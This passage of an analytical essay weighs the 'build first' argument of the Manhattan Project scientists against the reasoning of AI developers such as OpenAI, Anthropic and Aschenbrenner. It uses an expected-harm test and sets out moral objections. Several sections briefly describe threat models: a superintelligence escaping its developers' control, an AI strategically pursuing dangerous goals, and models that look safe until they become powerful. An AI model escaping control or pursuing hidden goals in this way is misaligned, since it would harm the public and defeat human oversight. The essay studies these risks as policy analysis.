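| Influence | A small company builds models a year behind the leaders because legislators consult only companies that build | The company does not affect who is first and cannot deter or dominate anyone; if it left, nobody would take its place |

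Tallarita also lists two motives that help explain why people build but do not justify it. One is national prestige, since states came to treat nuclear weapons as a mark of power. The other is disbelief that a catastrophe will happen. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in heavy atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely to happen. Tallarita sees the same habit in himself, since he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing how he lives. Such disbelief can make the fifth premise look more plausible than it is, because builders who cannot take a catastrophe seriously will underestimate the danger they add.

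### A simple test

The fifth premise compares the danger that building removes with the danger it adds. Five quantities are enough to write the comparison down:

- q₀ is the chance that the rival is first if we abstain.
- q₁ is the chance that the rival is first if we build.
- H is the harm if the rival is first.
- r is the extra chance of catastrophe that our own project adds.
- L is the harm of that catastrophe.

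Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If we abstain, the expected harm from the rival is q₀H. If we build, it falls to q₁H, but our project adds rL. Building therefore reduces the total only if q₁H + rL is less than q₀H. Rearranged, the condition is:

**(q₀ − q₁)H > rL**

Building is justified only if this is true. It may still be wrong for reasons that the calculation omits.

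The numbers in the next table are illustrative, not historical estimates. Both rows set H and L at 100 and r at 0.05.

| Date | q₀ | q₁ | Danger removed, (q₀ − q₁)H | Danger added, rL | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Late 1944 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5 | No |

In 1939 the project removes four times as much danger as it adds, but in late 1944 it adds ten times as much as it removes. The bomb is equally dangerous in both rows, and only the rival's chances change. A physicist could therefore have supported the project in 1939 and opposed it in 1944 without contradiction. Belfield similarly thinks the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew, even though they were mistaken about Germany.

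By 1944 the project had already created some of the danger, since stopping would not have erased the designs. That is a fair reason to use a lower r for that year, but with the other numbers unchanged, finishing the bomb would pass the test only if r were below 0.005, a tenth of its value in the table.

When L equals H, the two harms cancel and the test becomes:

**q₀ − q₁ > r**

The builder then only has to compare probabilities. In the example, 0.2 is greater than 0.05, but 0.005 is not. Since q₁ cannot be less than zero, q₀ must be greater than r for building to be worthwhile. If our project adds a five percent chance of an equally bad catastrophe, it is not worth building to stop a rival who has a four percent chance of being first, even if building would certainly stop that rival.

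The test allows people to build even when a rival is unlikely to succeed. With r at 0.05, a six percent chance of the rival succeeding would be enough if building removed that chance completely. Belfield's advice is stricter, because he wants scientists to be highly confident that a rival sprint is under way before they support one of their own. A commenter on his essay objected that under such uncertainty people should weigh the possible outcomes, including a murderous totalitarian state getting the first atomic bomb.

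The commenter is right about the method, because the confidence needed depends on the stakes. But Belfield's rule is sensible when one's own project is very dangerous. If r were 0.25 and the two harms were equal, the rival's chance of being first would have to be above 25 percent to justify building. Belfield replied that the decisions of 1939–42 were defensible and that accurate information in 1942 or 1943 would have been useful. The test also supports his point about information, since spies who learned that q₀ was close to 0.01 could have changed its result years before the bomb was ready, for far less money than the bomb cost.

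### What goes into the danger we add

The sixth premise affects how large r is. If builders can stop once Germany is beaten, they may leave out much of what the bomb could do afterwards. Otherwise, they have to count all of it from the start. If that raised r from 0.05 to 0.25, the danger added would be 25, and even the 1939 project would fail.

Stopping also removes less danger than one might hope. The philosopher John Forge points out in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) that weapons research produces designs before it produces weapons, and that designs do not wear out. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he had invented his rifle to protect his country. Sixty years later, insurgents in Iraq were using it, and he was distressed to see it kill peaceful people. The implosion design from Los Alamos likewise became part of later thermonuclear weapons.

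Forge suggests, half seriously, that scientists should work on weapons only when their country faces an immediate threat. They would keep the patents, license the designs until the threat has passed, and have the remaining weapons destroyed. He concedes this may be utopian. Szilard had a patent on the chain reaction, but it gave him no control over the bomb.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project to build superintelligence would add three dangers: war with a rival that tries to stop the project, loss of control over the finished system, and so much power for those who control it that democracy at home could not survive. They argue that anyone who wants to race must already believe that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power. A system that strong would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control, so people who think H is enormous must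 accept that L is enormous too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

Miotti goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, saying that superintelligence would threaten every nation whichever country developed it. If that is right, L equals H, and r is roughly the chance that we succeed in building it. The project then cannot pass the test, because it keeps the rival from being first mainly by being first itself, and so can at best replace one catastrophe with another. Supporters of building first have to reply that their own superintelligence would be less likely to escape control than the rival's. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban, asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it, but his claim shows that the argument for building first depends heavily on that reply.

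### Other actors' responses and agreements

The test treats the rival's chances as two fixed numbers, but the rival may react to what we do. If our project prompts a hesitant rival to start its own, q₁ may be higher than q₀, in which case building increases the danger it was meant to reduce. A careful builder would try to account for this when estimating q₁, but the rival's reaction is hard to predict, particularly when both sides work in secret.

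The test also includes only one rival. A calculation about Germany in 1939 would have left out the Soviet Union, the next country to build a bomb. Other countries may want a weapon because someone else has it. Tallarita quotes Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who worked for years to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Butler found that states with nuclear weapons had failed abjectly to persuade others that their own security justified having them while other countries' security did not.

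A rival can apply the same test to us. Forge imagines a nuclear scientist in a country that a powerful nuclear state has declared a pariah. She can reason that her country needs a bomb to deter an attack, just as Frisch and Peierls did for Britain. There may be a fact about which country is the worse actor, but she and her counterparts abroad will probably disagree about it.

Katzke and Futerman develop this point for superintelligence. If it would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that saw us approaching it would have strong reason to attack our data centres or chip factories before we finished. We could avoid this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or believed it could still win the race. They think a project of the necessary size probably could not stay secret. A rival that expected to win would probably be close behind us,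 so our own victory would be uncertain. As H grows, then, building removes more danger but also gives the rival more reason to go to war.

The test also leaves out agreements, since it compares building only with abstaining unilaterally. Let qₐ be the chance that the rival builds first despite an agreement that neither side will build. If the agreement adds no danger of its own, building is better only if (qₐ − q₁)H is greater than rL. Suppose an agreement could have reduced the rival's chance from the 0.3 in the 1939 example to 0.12. Building would have reduced it to 0.1, removing two more units of danger than the agreement but adding five, so the agreement would have been better, even though building was much better than abstaining unilaterally.

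No such agreement was available in 1939. Szilard could not get even a friendly laboratory in Paris to delay its papers, and nobody could have inspected laboratories in Nazi Germany. Katzke and Futerman think the prospects for an agreement on superintelligence are better. They regard the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will. They argue that inspectors could reduce that fear because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. The second claim is open to doubt, because the most capable general-purpose models of 2026 are commercial products, and a company might reach superintelligence by improving them.

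### Moral limits on what one may build

The test adds up harms regardless of who suffers or causes them. Many people think both matter. MacAskill discusses a standard example in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. Counting lives favours the operation, yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong. He considers two kinds of objection to harmful work, one based on its victims and the other on the worker's integrity.

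His answer to the first is that a replaceable worker may make no victim worse off, because the replacement would have caused the same harm. This may excuse the petrochemical engineer, but it hardly excuses the builders of the atomic bomb. They feared a German bomb, but the American bombs killed mostly Japanese civilians, whom a German bomb had not endangered. A project can reduce the total expected harm and still impose terrible harm on people who would otherwise have escaped it.

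The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in 1973 that illustrates the objection from integrity. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work and is told of a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only consequences matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, which is that George would have to act against the commitments on which he had built his life merely because someone else was ready to do worse. The case has the same form as the build-first argument, with the more enthusiastic chemist as the rival.

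MacAskill accepts that such objections have some force. He considers work for an arms company morally controversial and defends it in some circumstances, if the worker gives enough of her pay to good causes. But he calls working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard reprehensible. Somebody else would take those jobs too, so replaceability alone cannot make a job acceptable.

Forge draws the line much earlier. He defends what he calls the means principle, which holds that people who knowingly equip others to do unjustified harm act wrongly themselves. A scientist who designs a weapon cannot escape blame by pointing out that she never fires it, because it is made to be fired. She may answer that it is meant to prevent harm through deterrence. Forge replies that deterrence is a relationship between particular states at a particular time, and the weapons can outlast it. When the Cold War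 ended, the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had been part of its nuclear deterrent and used them in the Gulf Wars.

In 2007 Forge still allowed weapons research when a country faced an immediate threat. In 2021 he took a stricter position in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, arguing against Jai Galliott that a moral person must not do weapons research at all. Galliott replied that a blanket prohibition on AI in weapons lacked nuance and would have unintended consequences.

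Forge's later rule would have kept Szilard out of the bomb project in 1939 no matter how likely a German bomb was, which is hard to accept if refusal might have left only Hitler with one. Forge's earlier position is easier to defend. It would have allowed Szilard to start and required him to reconsider once the German threat had gone, though it could not have given him the power to stop the project.

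## Whom AI developers have wanted to beat, from Google to China

Szilard wanted to beat a hostile state on the edge of war, whereas OpenAI's founders first wanted to beat Google, an American company. AI developers did not make China the main rival in their public arguments until 2024. As the rival changed, so did the harm they feared and their explanation of how building first would help.

### Google and DeepMind

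In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator (YC), emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

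Altman thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked, and the project would comply with and actively support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

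Altman's email contains the first two premises of the build-first argument, that the technology will come and that the wrong actor may get it first. He did not say why Google would be worse than anyone else, or mention the danger his own project might add. He did not need to in a short message to someone who shared his worry, and later emails explain some of what he left out. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and said seemed the safest. The harm he had in mind was probably one company holding all the power.

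Musk was blunter, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In another email that month, which OpenAI (2024) later published, he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind might not pass 50 percent within two or three years but would probably pass 10 percent. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned in much the same way about Germany, although they knew far less about their rival than Musk did about DeepMind, which regularly published its research.

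The founders' case for preferring OpenAI to Google depended on OpenAI sharing what it built. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, replied that openness was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it attracted recruits, but that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. OpenAI then differed from Google mainly in its promise about who would benefit later, and outsiders could not check that promise in advance.

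### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed far more money. In July, Sutskever proposed going from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. He wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance to set the initial conditions under which AGI was born. He was claiming that whoever built AGI first could shape what came after it.

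Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that "they" would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI's founders were privately discussing China as a rival seven years before it dominated the public argument, though Musk's concern at this point was that China would steal OpenAI's work rather than that it was likely to win a race.

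The founders then fell out over who would run the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and have initial control. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis could create one, and argued that for the same reason it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

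Sutskever and Brockman applied Musk's argument about Hassabis to Musk himself. If the harm comes from one person controlling AGI, replacing Hassabis with someone else prevents it only if the replacement cannot keep control either. Musk had told them that their power to leave would restrain him. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would be far more important than any individual. Their reasoning counts against Belfield's hope that scientists can influence a dangerous programme by threatening to leave, at least once it is close to success. Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

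OpenAI published these messages while Musk was suing it, and selected them to show that he had wanted control. The emails are also court documents, and some support Musk's side. He had not proposed the dictatorship his colleagues feared. A week before the quarrel he had written that his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about 25 percent of the influence.

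In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Brockman's reply contains the clearest objection to racing in the founders' correspondence. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. In his view, OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race. In terms of the earlier test, he thought that a catastrophe from one's own project (L) could be at least as harmful as the rival being first (H). He was also thinking about OpenAI's reputation, since he made the point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called its biggest tool.

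Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a zero percent chance of being relevant without a dramatic change, "Not 1%", and that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out when it published the email. The name appears as Demis in the Tech Emails Files, an index of the trial exhibits.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

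OpenAI's 2018 charter turned Brockman's worry about a last-minute race into a formal commitment. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the late stage of development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

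This was an attempt to meet the sixth premise, that the builder can stop or change course. The clause applied only if the likely winner was safe enough for OpenAI to help, so OpenAI could keep racing against anyone it distrusted. If Altman had still thought of Google as he did in 2015, a Google lead would not have triggered it. OpenAI also did not say who would decide whether another project was value-aligned, and a company about to lose a race has an interest in deciding that its rival is not.

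In the same charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This influence argument can conflict with its promise to stop competing, since a developer that stops may lose the position that it says gives it influence. OpenAI later described the promise more loosely in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI development.

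### Anthropic and less careful developers

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) does not name a rival. The company feared that rapid progress would set off competitive races in which corporations or nations deployed untrustworthy systems. The result could be catastrophic, either because an AI system strategically pursued dangerous goals or because it made innocent mistakes when the stakes were high.

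Anthropic's main reason for building was research. It gave four grounds for doing safety work on the largest models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their answers.
- Researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow.
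- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

None of these requires being first. A laboratory some months behind the leader could do most of this research, and Anthropic took roughly this approach in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring, used it for safety research, and released Claude only after the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its methods for making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

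Anthropic admitted that its strategy involved a difficult trade-off. Safety-motivated research might accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful developers studying outdated systems. The company also thought that nobody should build very advanced AI if the safety problem proved essentially unsolvable, and that its own role would then be to gather evidence and sound the alarm. It warned that signs of an unsolvable problem might be sudden and hard to spot, and that models might look safe until they became very powerful. A developer relying on such signs could easily stop too late.

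*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeatedly giving investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. The accusation is a critic's account of what people understood from conversations, and Anthropic made no such promise in its 2023 statement. But by November 2026 the company had the top-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis index, so the research argument for staying close to the frontier no longer explains its position.

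### Aschenbrenner's case for beating China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which the rival to beat was the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming, and that they might go down in history "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller".

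The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* describes two harms, the first of which is military defeat. Superintelligence would act as billions of automated scientists and engineers and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner's example of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, when he estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might have a similar effect.

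The second harm is permanent dictatorship. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might turn against them. A ruler with obedient robot forces and AI systems that checked every citizen for dissent would not need them, and could stay in power indefinitely.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows little about how a lead would work against a country that has them. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could probably disable a nuclear deterrent before anyone used it, but his evidence consists of possible future inventions, such as sensors that find submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles.

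He conceded that Western laboratories were well ahead and that he did not know the Party's intentions. But he expected China to become competitive if its leaders began to take AGI seriously. It could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories.

Aschenbrenner also argued that leading would make AI safer, which addresses the fifth premise. Developers might need to pause for six months at a critical moment or devote much of their computing power to safety. He thought they could do so with a two-year lead, but would almost certainly race on with a two-month lead. In the terms of the test, a longer lead reduces r, the extra chance of catastrophe from one's own project, but only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. Aschenbrenner also thought that a few months might decide a war, which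 would give a government a strong reason to keep every month of its lead. For the same reason, he dismissed a treaty as fanciful, since either side could gain too much by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections.

In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast and compared it with the bomb. In his account, officials ignored Szilard at first, but the government acted once most scientists believed a bomb was near. This makes the decision look more automatic than it was, since the British report had little effect in Washington until Oliphant's visit.

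*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, questions whether AGI resembles a bomb. AGI might instead be "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and knowledge to make different products. A government could then keep particular military uses secret without controlling the whole industry, as it does with most military technology. The reply also asks which hard step the United States could prevent China from reproducing. For the bomb, the hard step was clearly producing uranium-235 and plutonium.

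Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in people believing his forecast. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. That does not make his reasoning wrong, and someone who sincerely believed AGI was coming would probably invest in it.

### Altman, Amodei and the democracies

Altman argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits widely or authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their power, and he saw no third option. The day after the American election in November, he posted that it was "critically important" for the United States to maintain its lead in developing AI with democratic values. Fortune (2024) described the post as part of technology executives' efforts to win over the incoming Trump administration.

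Naming China as the rival weakens the case for any particular American company. When the rival was Google, it mattered that OpenAI came first, but if the rival is China, a victory for Google or Anthropic would do just as well. A race among American companies could even hurt, by using up the time that Aschenbrenner wanted to save for safety. To justify racing each other, the companies still need the older claim that some American developers are worse than others.

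Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its aims, until even its adversaries found it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

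His plan works only if the lead lasts long enough for bargaining. It does not require war, but a rival might attack before the lead was secure, as Katzke and Futerman object. In January 2025 Amodei argued for strict controls on chip exports in an essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek. If China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with the most powerful models, at least for a time. Such controls make the rival less likely to be first without adding the danger of a faster project at home, so someone who rejected the build-first argument could also support them.

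### The Manhattan Project label in Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI through long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Private contractors such as DuPont also did much of the work in the 1940s, but the companies in the new program would own the technology they had already developed.

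*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with popularizing an idea that Silicon Valley had discussed for years. It claims that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and calls for much stronger security. If the claim is true, it undermines the fourth premise, because building first does not keep the technology from a rival who can copy it, as the Soviet Union copied work from the first Manhattan Project.

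Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the label more loosely. In February 2025, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" and said the United States had to win it. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data with AI models to speed up research. The mission is part of the competition with China, but it is a programme for using AI in science. It does not commit the government to building AGI first, as the commission had proposed, or bring the AI companies under one command, as Aschenbrenner had predicted.

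### The argument in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic restated its reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model to think and behave. It called its position "a calculated bet" and argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". This is closer to the build-first argument than the 2023 statement was, because the comparison with less safety-focused developers now comes first and the research case appears only as a reference to the earlier document. The argument also depends on powerful AI coming regardless, yet a leading developer helps to determine whether it comes and how soon.

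Amodei defended the "if" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* the same month. He thought stopping was unrealistic because other companies would build the technology almost as fast, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped. He again proposed denying those countries chips to give the democracies time to build more carefully. He also listed AI companies among those that might use powerful AI to seize power, the danger Sutskever and Brockman had raised with Musk in 2017.

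Altman described Chinese companies as "near the frontier" in some areas and behind American ones in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'*. But Altman (2026) did not mention China in *Our principles*, which set out OpenAI's aims in April. He wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or people would hold decentralised power, and that OpenAI wanted the second. Earlier that month, he had written on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". Euronews (2026) quotes his remedy, which was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring".

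In Tolkien's novels, even good people cannot use the ring safely, so the comparison counts against the idea that AGI is safe in the right hands. Altman nevertheless proposes that OpenAI build the technology and give people access to it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he did not offer competing providers as the alternative to concentration. Users with access to a model do not control it, and OpenAI could remain a central provider while describing its work as decentralisation.

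Altman's principles also leave out the promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safer project. Euronews inferred from this omission that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman neither mentioned the charter nor withdrew the clause. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply to more situations than the old promise, because it does not depend on a trustworthy competitor being ahead. But Altman did not say what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to giving up its own project.

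No leading developer had rejected the whole argument by November 2026, although some had joined calls to slow down. Alexandr Wang came closest when he questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Without that assumption, Altman would have had to explain in his 2015 email why building AI was better than trying to stop it.

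## Whether the argument came from the Manhattan Project

Altman used the words "Manhattan Project" in the email that led to OpenAI, and Amodei counts a history of the bomb among his favourite books. The AI companies may have taken their reason for building from the physicists of 1939, but people can also arrive at the same argument separately. Frisch and Peierls, for example, made the case for a British bomb in March 1940, apparently without knowing about the letter Einstein had signed seven months earlier.

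The best evidence of influence would be a document, written at the time of a decision, in which a developer cites the Manhattan Project as a reason for it. Proof that the decision-makers had already studied the project's history would be weaker but still useful. Similarity between the two arguments is the weakest evidence, because anyone who fears a competitor can think of building first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a founder who knew the history would be 90 percent likely to argue this way, and a founder who had never heard of it 60 percent likely. Hearing the argument would then multiply the odds that the founder knew the history by only 1.5.

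### The phrase in Altman's email

Altman's May 2015 email to Musk, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces, is six sentences long. The first three give his whole reason for wanting to beat Google. He asks only in the fourth whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and the last two concern recruitment, ownership, pay and regulation.

The phrase therefore describes a way of organising the work. Americans have called for a Manhattan Project for energy, cancer and many other things, usually meaning that the country should gather the best people and fund them well. Hassabis has likened DeepMind to the Apollo programme in much the same sense. If Altman had asked Musk about "an Apollo programme for AI", his reason for wanting to beat Google would have been the same.

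Altman's email also lacks much of what made the Manhattan Project distinctive. He did not mention Germany, Szilard, a war or a weapon. The American government owned the bomb project and kept it secret even from most of the people who worked on it, whereas Altman wanted AI to belong to the world.

The other reading has some support. Altman wrote the phrase immediately after a sentence about being first, and the Manhattan Project is the best-known race for a dangerous technology. If he had been thinking only about recruitment, he could have named a famous laboratory that was not racing anyone. He may well have been thinking of the race with Germany too. But while the email is evidence that he saw the bomb project as a model for hiring, it only weakly suggests that he took his reason for wanting to be first from it.

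### Altman and Oppenheimer

Altman made fuller comparisons later, at a 2019 dinner with Cade Metz of the New York Times, who described the conversation in a 2023 profile. Altman said the Manhattan Project was on the scale that OpenAI aspired to. He also paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible, and pointed out that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday.

The remark about technology is the first premise of the build-first argument, so Altman connected part of his reasoning to Oppenheimer. But he had told Musk four years earlier, without mentioning Oppenheimer, that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, so in 2019 he was citing Oppenheimer for something he already believed. His comparison of scale is again about ambition.

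When the film *Oppenheimer* came out in July 2023, Altman complained on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had failed to. He seems to have admired the Manhattan Project mainly as a feat of science and organisation. None of these remarks shows that the lesson he took from it was the danger of someone worse building a powerful technology first.

### Rhodes's book at Anthropic

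The history that AI researchers read most is Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which won the Pulitzer Prize. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews said he had found that accounts of the Manhattan Project were required reading among some AI researchers, and that leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly described the risks of AI in nuclear terms.

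The best evidence concerns Anthropic. In 2026 Cory Weinberg of The Information called the book essential reading for the company's employees. Their book club had ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes and his wife had travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to its members. This shows what the staff were interested in more than four years after the founders started the company, but it doesn't explain why the founders started it.

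Amodei's own reading matters more because some of it came earlier. In August 2023 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked him which Manhattan Project scientist had acted most ethically. Amodei said he was "a fan of Szilard", and praised his foresight, his secrecy and his opposition to dropping the bomb. He also said that reading "that book" had affected how he shared his own work. While at OpenAI he had written a memo about what he called the big blob of compute, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power and data. After reading the book he showed the memo to only a few people, and he showed some other documents to almost nobody.

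He did not give the book's title, but it was almost certainly Rhodes's. This is the clearest known case of the bomb's history changing what an AI developer did, and Amodei copied Szilard's secrecy. He left the letter to Roosevelt out of his account of Szilard, although it is the part of Szilard's career most like founding an AI company to get ahead of someone worse.

Patel also asked what Amodei would have done if the government had wanted research from him that nobody else could supply. Amodei answered that in a war with the Nazis he saw little choice but to do it, if it was possible, since someone would probably manage it within about ten years. He accepts the build-first argument for the 1940s. His answer does not show that he based his reasoning about AI on the bomb, and he warned in the same interview that people in his position could easily have delusions of grandeur about matching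 the Manhattan Project.

Some of Anthropic's habits resemble the project's but may not come from it. Amodei told Patel that the company shared a given method for training models more efficiently only with employees who needed to know about it. Groves had imposed the same rule on his factories. The women who operated the magnetic separators at Oak Ridge learned to keep a needle in the right place on a dial and did not know what they were making. But Amodei compared his rule to the practice of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and a company with valuable secrets has reason to adopt such a rule without a historical model.

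In Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), the interviewer asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. Amodei said he identified most with Szilard, and called Oppenheimer "a failure case". He did not think that larger-than-life people who put themselves at the centre of everything would bring the world safely through the development of powerful AI. He said powerful actors would have to check one another.

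The preference is understandable, but Amodei's position is not much like Szilard's. Szilard never ran a large laboratory, and he spent years asking other people for small sums of money. By the time of the interview, Amodei headed a company that investors valued at nearly a trillion dollars. He can decide what it builds, which even Oppenheimer could not do at Los Alamos, because Groves was in charge.

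Not all of his employees have shared his view of Oppenheimer. Kevin Roose, who visited Anthropic for the New York Times in 2023, reported that some of them compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers because they faced moral choices about a powerful technology. That comparison expresses a feeling of responsibility, which could lead someone to build first or to resign.

### What Rhodes thinks his readers should learn

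Rhodes does not draw the build-first lesson from his own book. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2023, he talked mostly about unintended consequences. He said every country that worked on the bomb imagined a weapon that would surpass all others and increase its national power. He compared this to the One Ring in Tolkien, the image Altman later used for AGI. Rhodes argued that the bomb instead limited national power, because states that had it could no longer safely fight each other on a large scale.

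Rhodes supported this with figures for deaths from war, which he said rose almost exponentially from the eighteenth century to a peak of about 15 million in 1943. After 1945 they fell to between one and two million a year and stayed there. The fall fits his explanation, but also others, including alliances, trade and the exhaustion of the countries that had fought. Rhodes was also uneasy about his conclusion, because the peace depends on a standing threat to destroy the human world. He found it terrifying that Pakistan in 1999 and then Russia in Ukraine had used nuclear weapons as cover for a conventional war.

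If Rhodes is right, the first country to get a powerful technology is unlikely to dominate the others for long. Sutskever hoped for nearly the opposite when he wrote of an overwhelming hardware advantage.

Rhodes told Patel that AI would be at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. By 2026 he was putting more weight on how societies adapt. He told The Information that AI gave him déjà vu because people had feared that earlier technologies would destroy the world too. When the British began burning coal in the seventeenth century, preachers called it the devil's excrement, and people later protested against cars. In time, he said, people place legal, moral and cultural controls on a technology until they have made it a human artefact.

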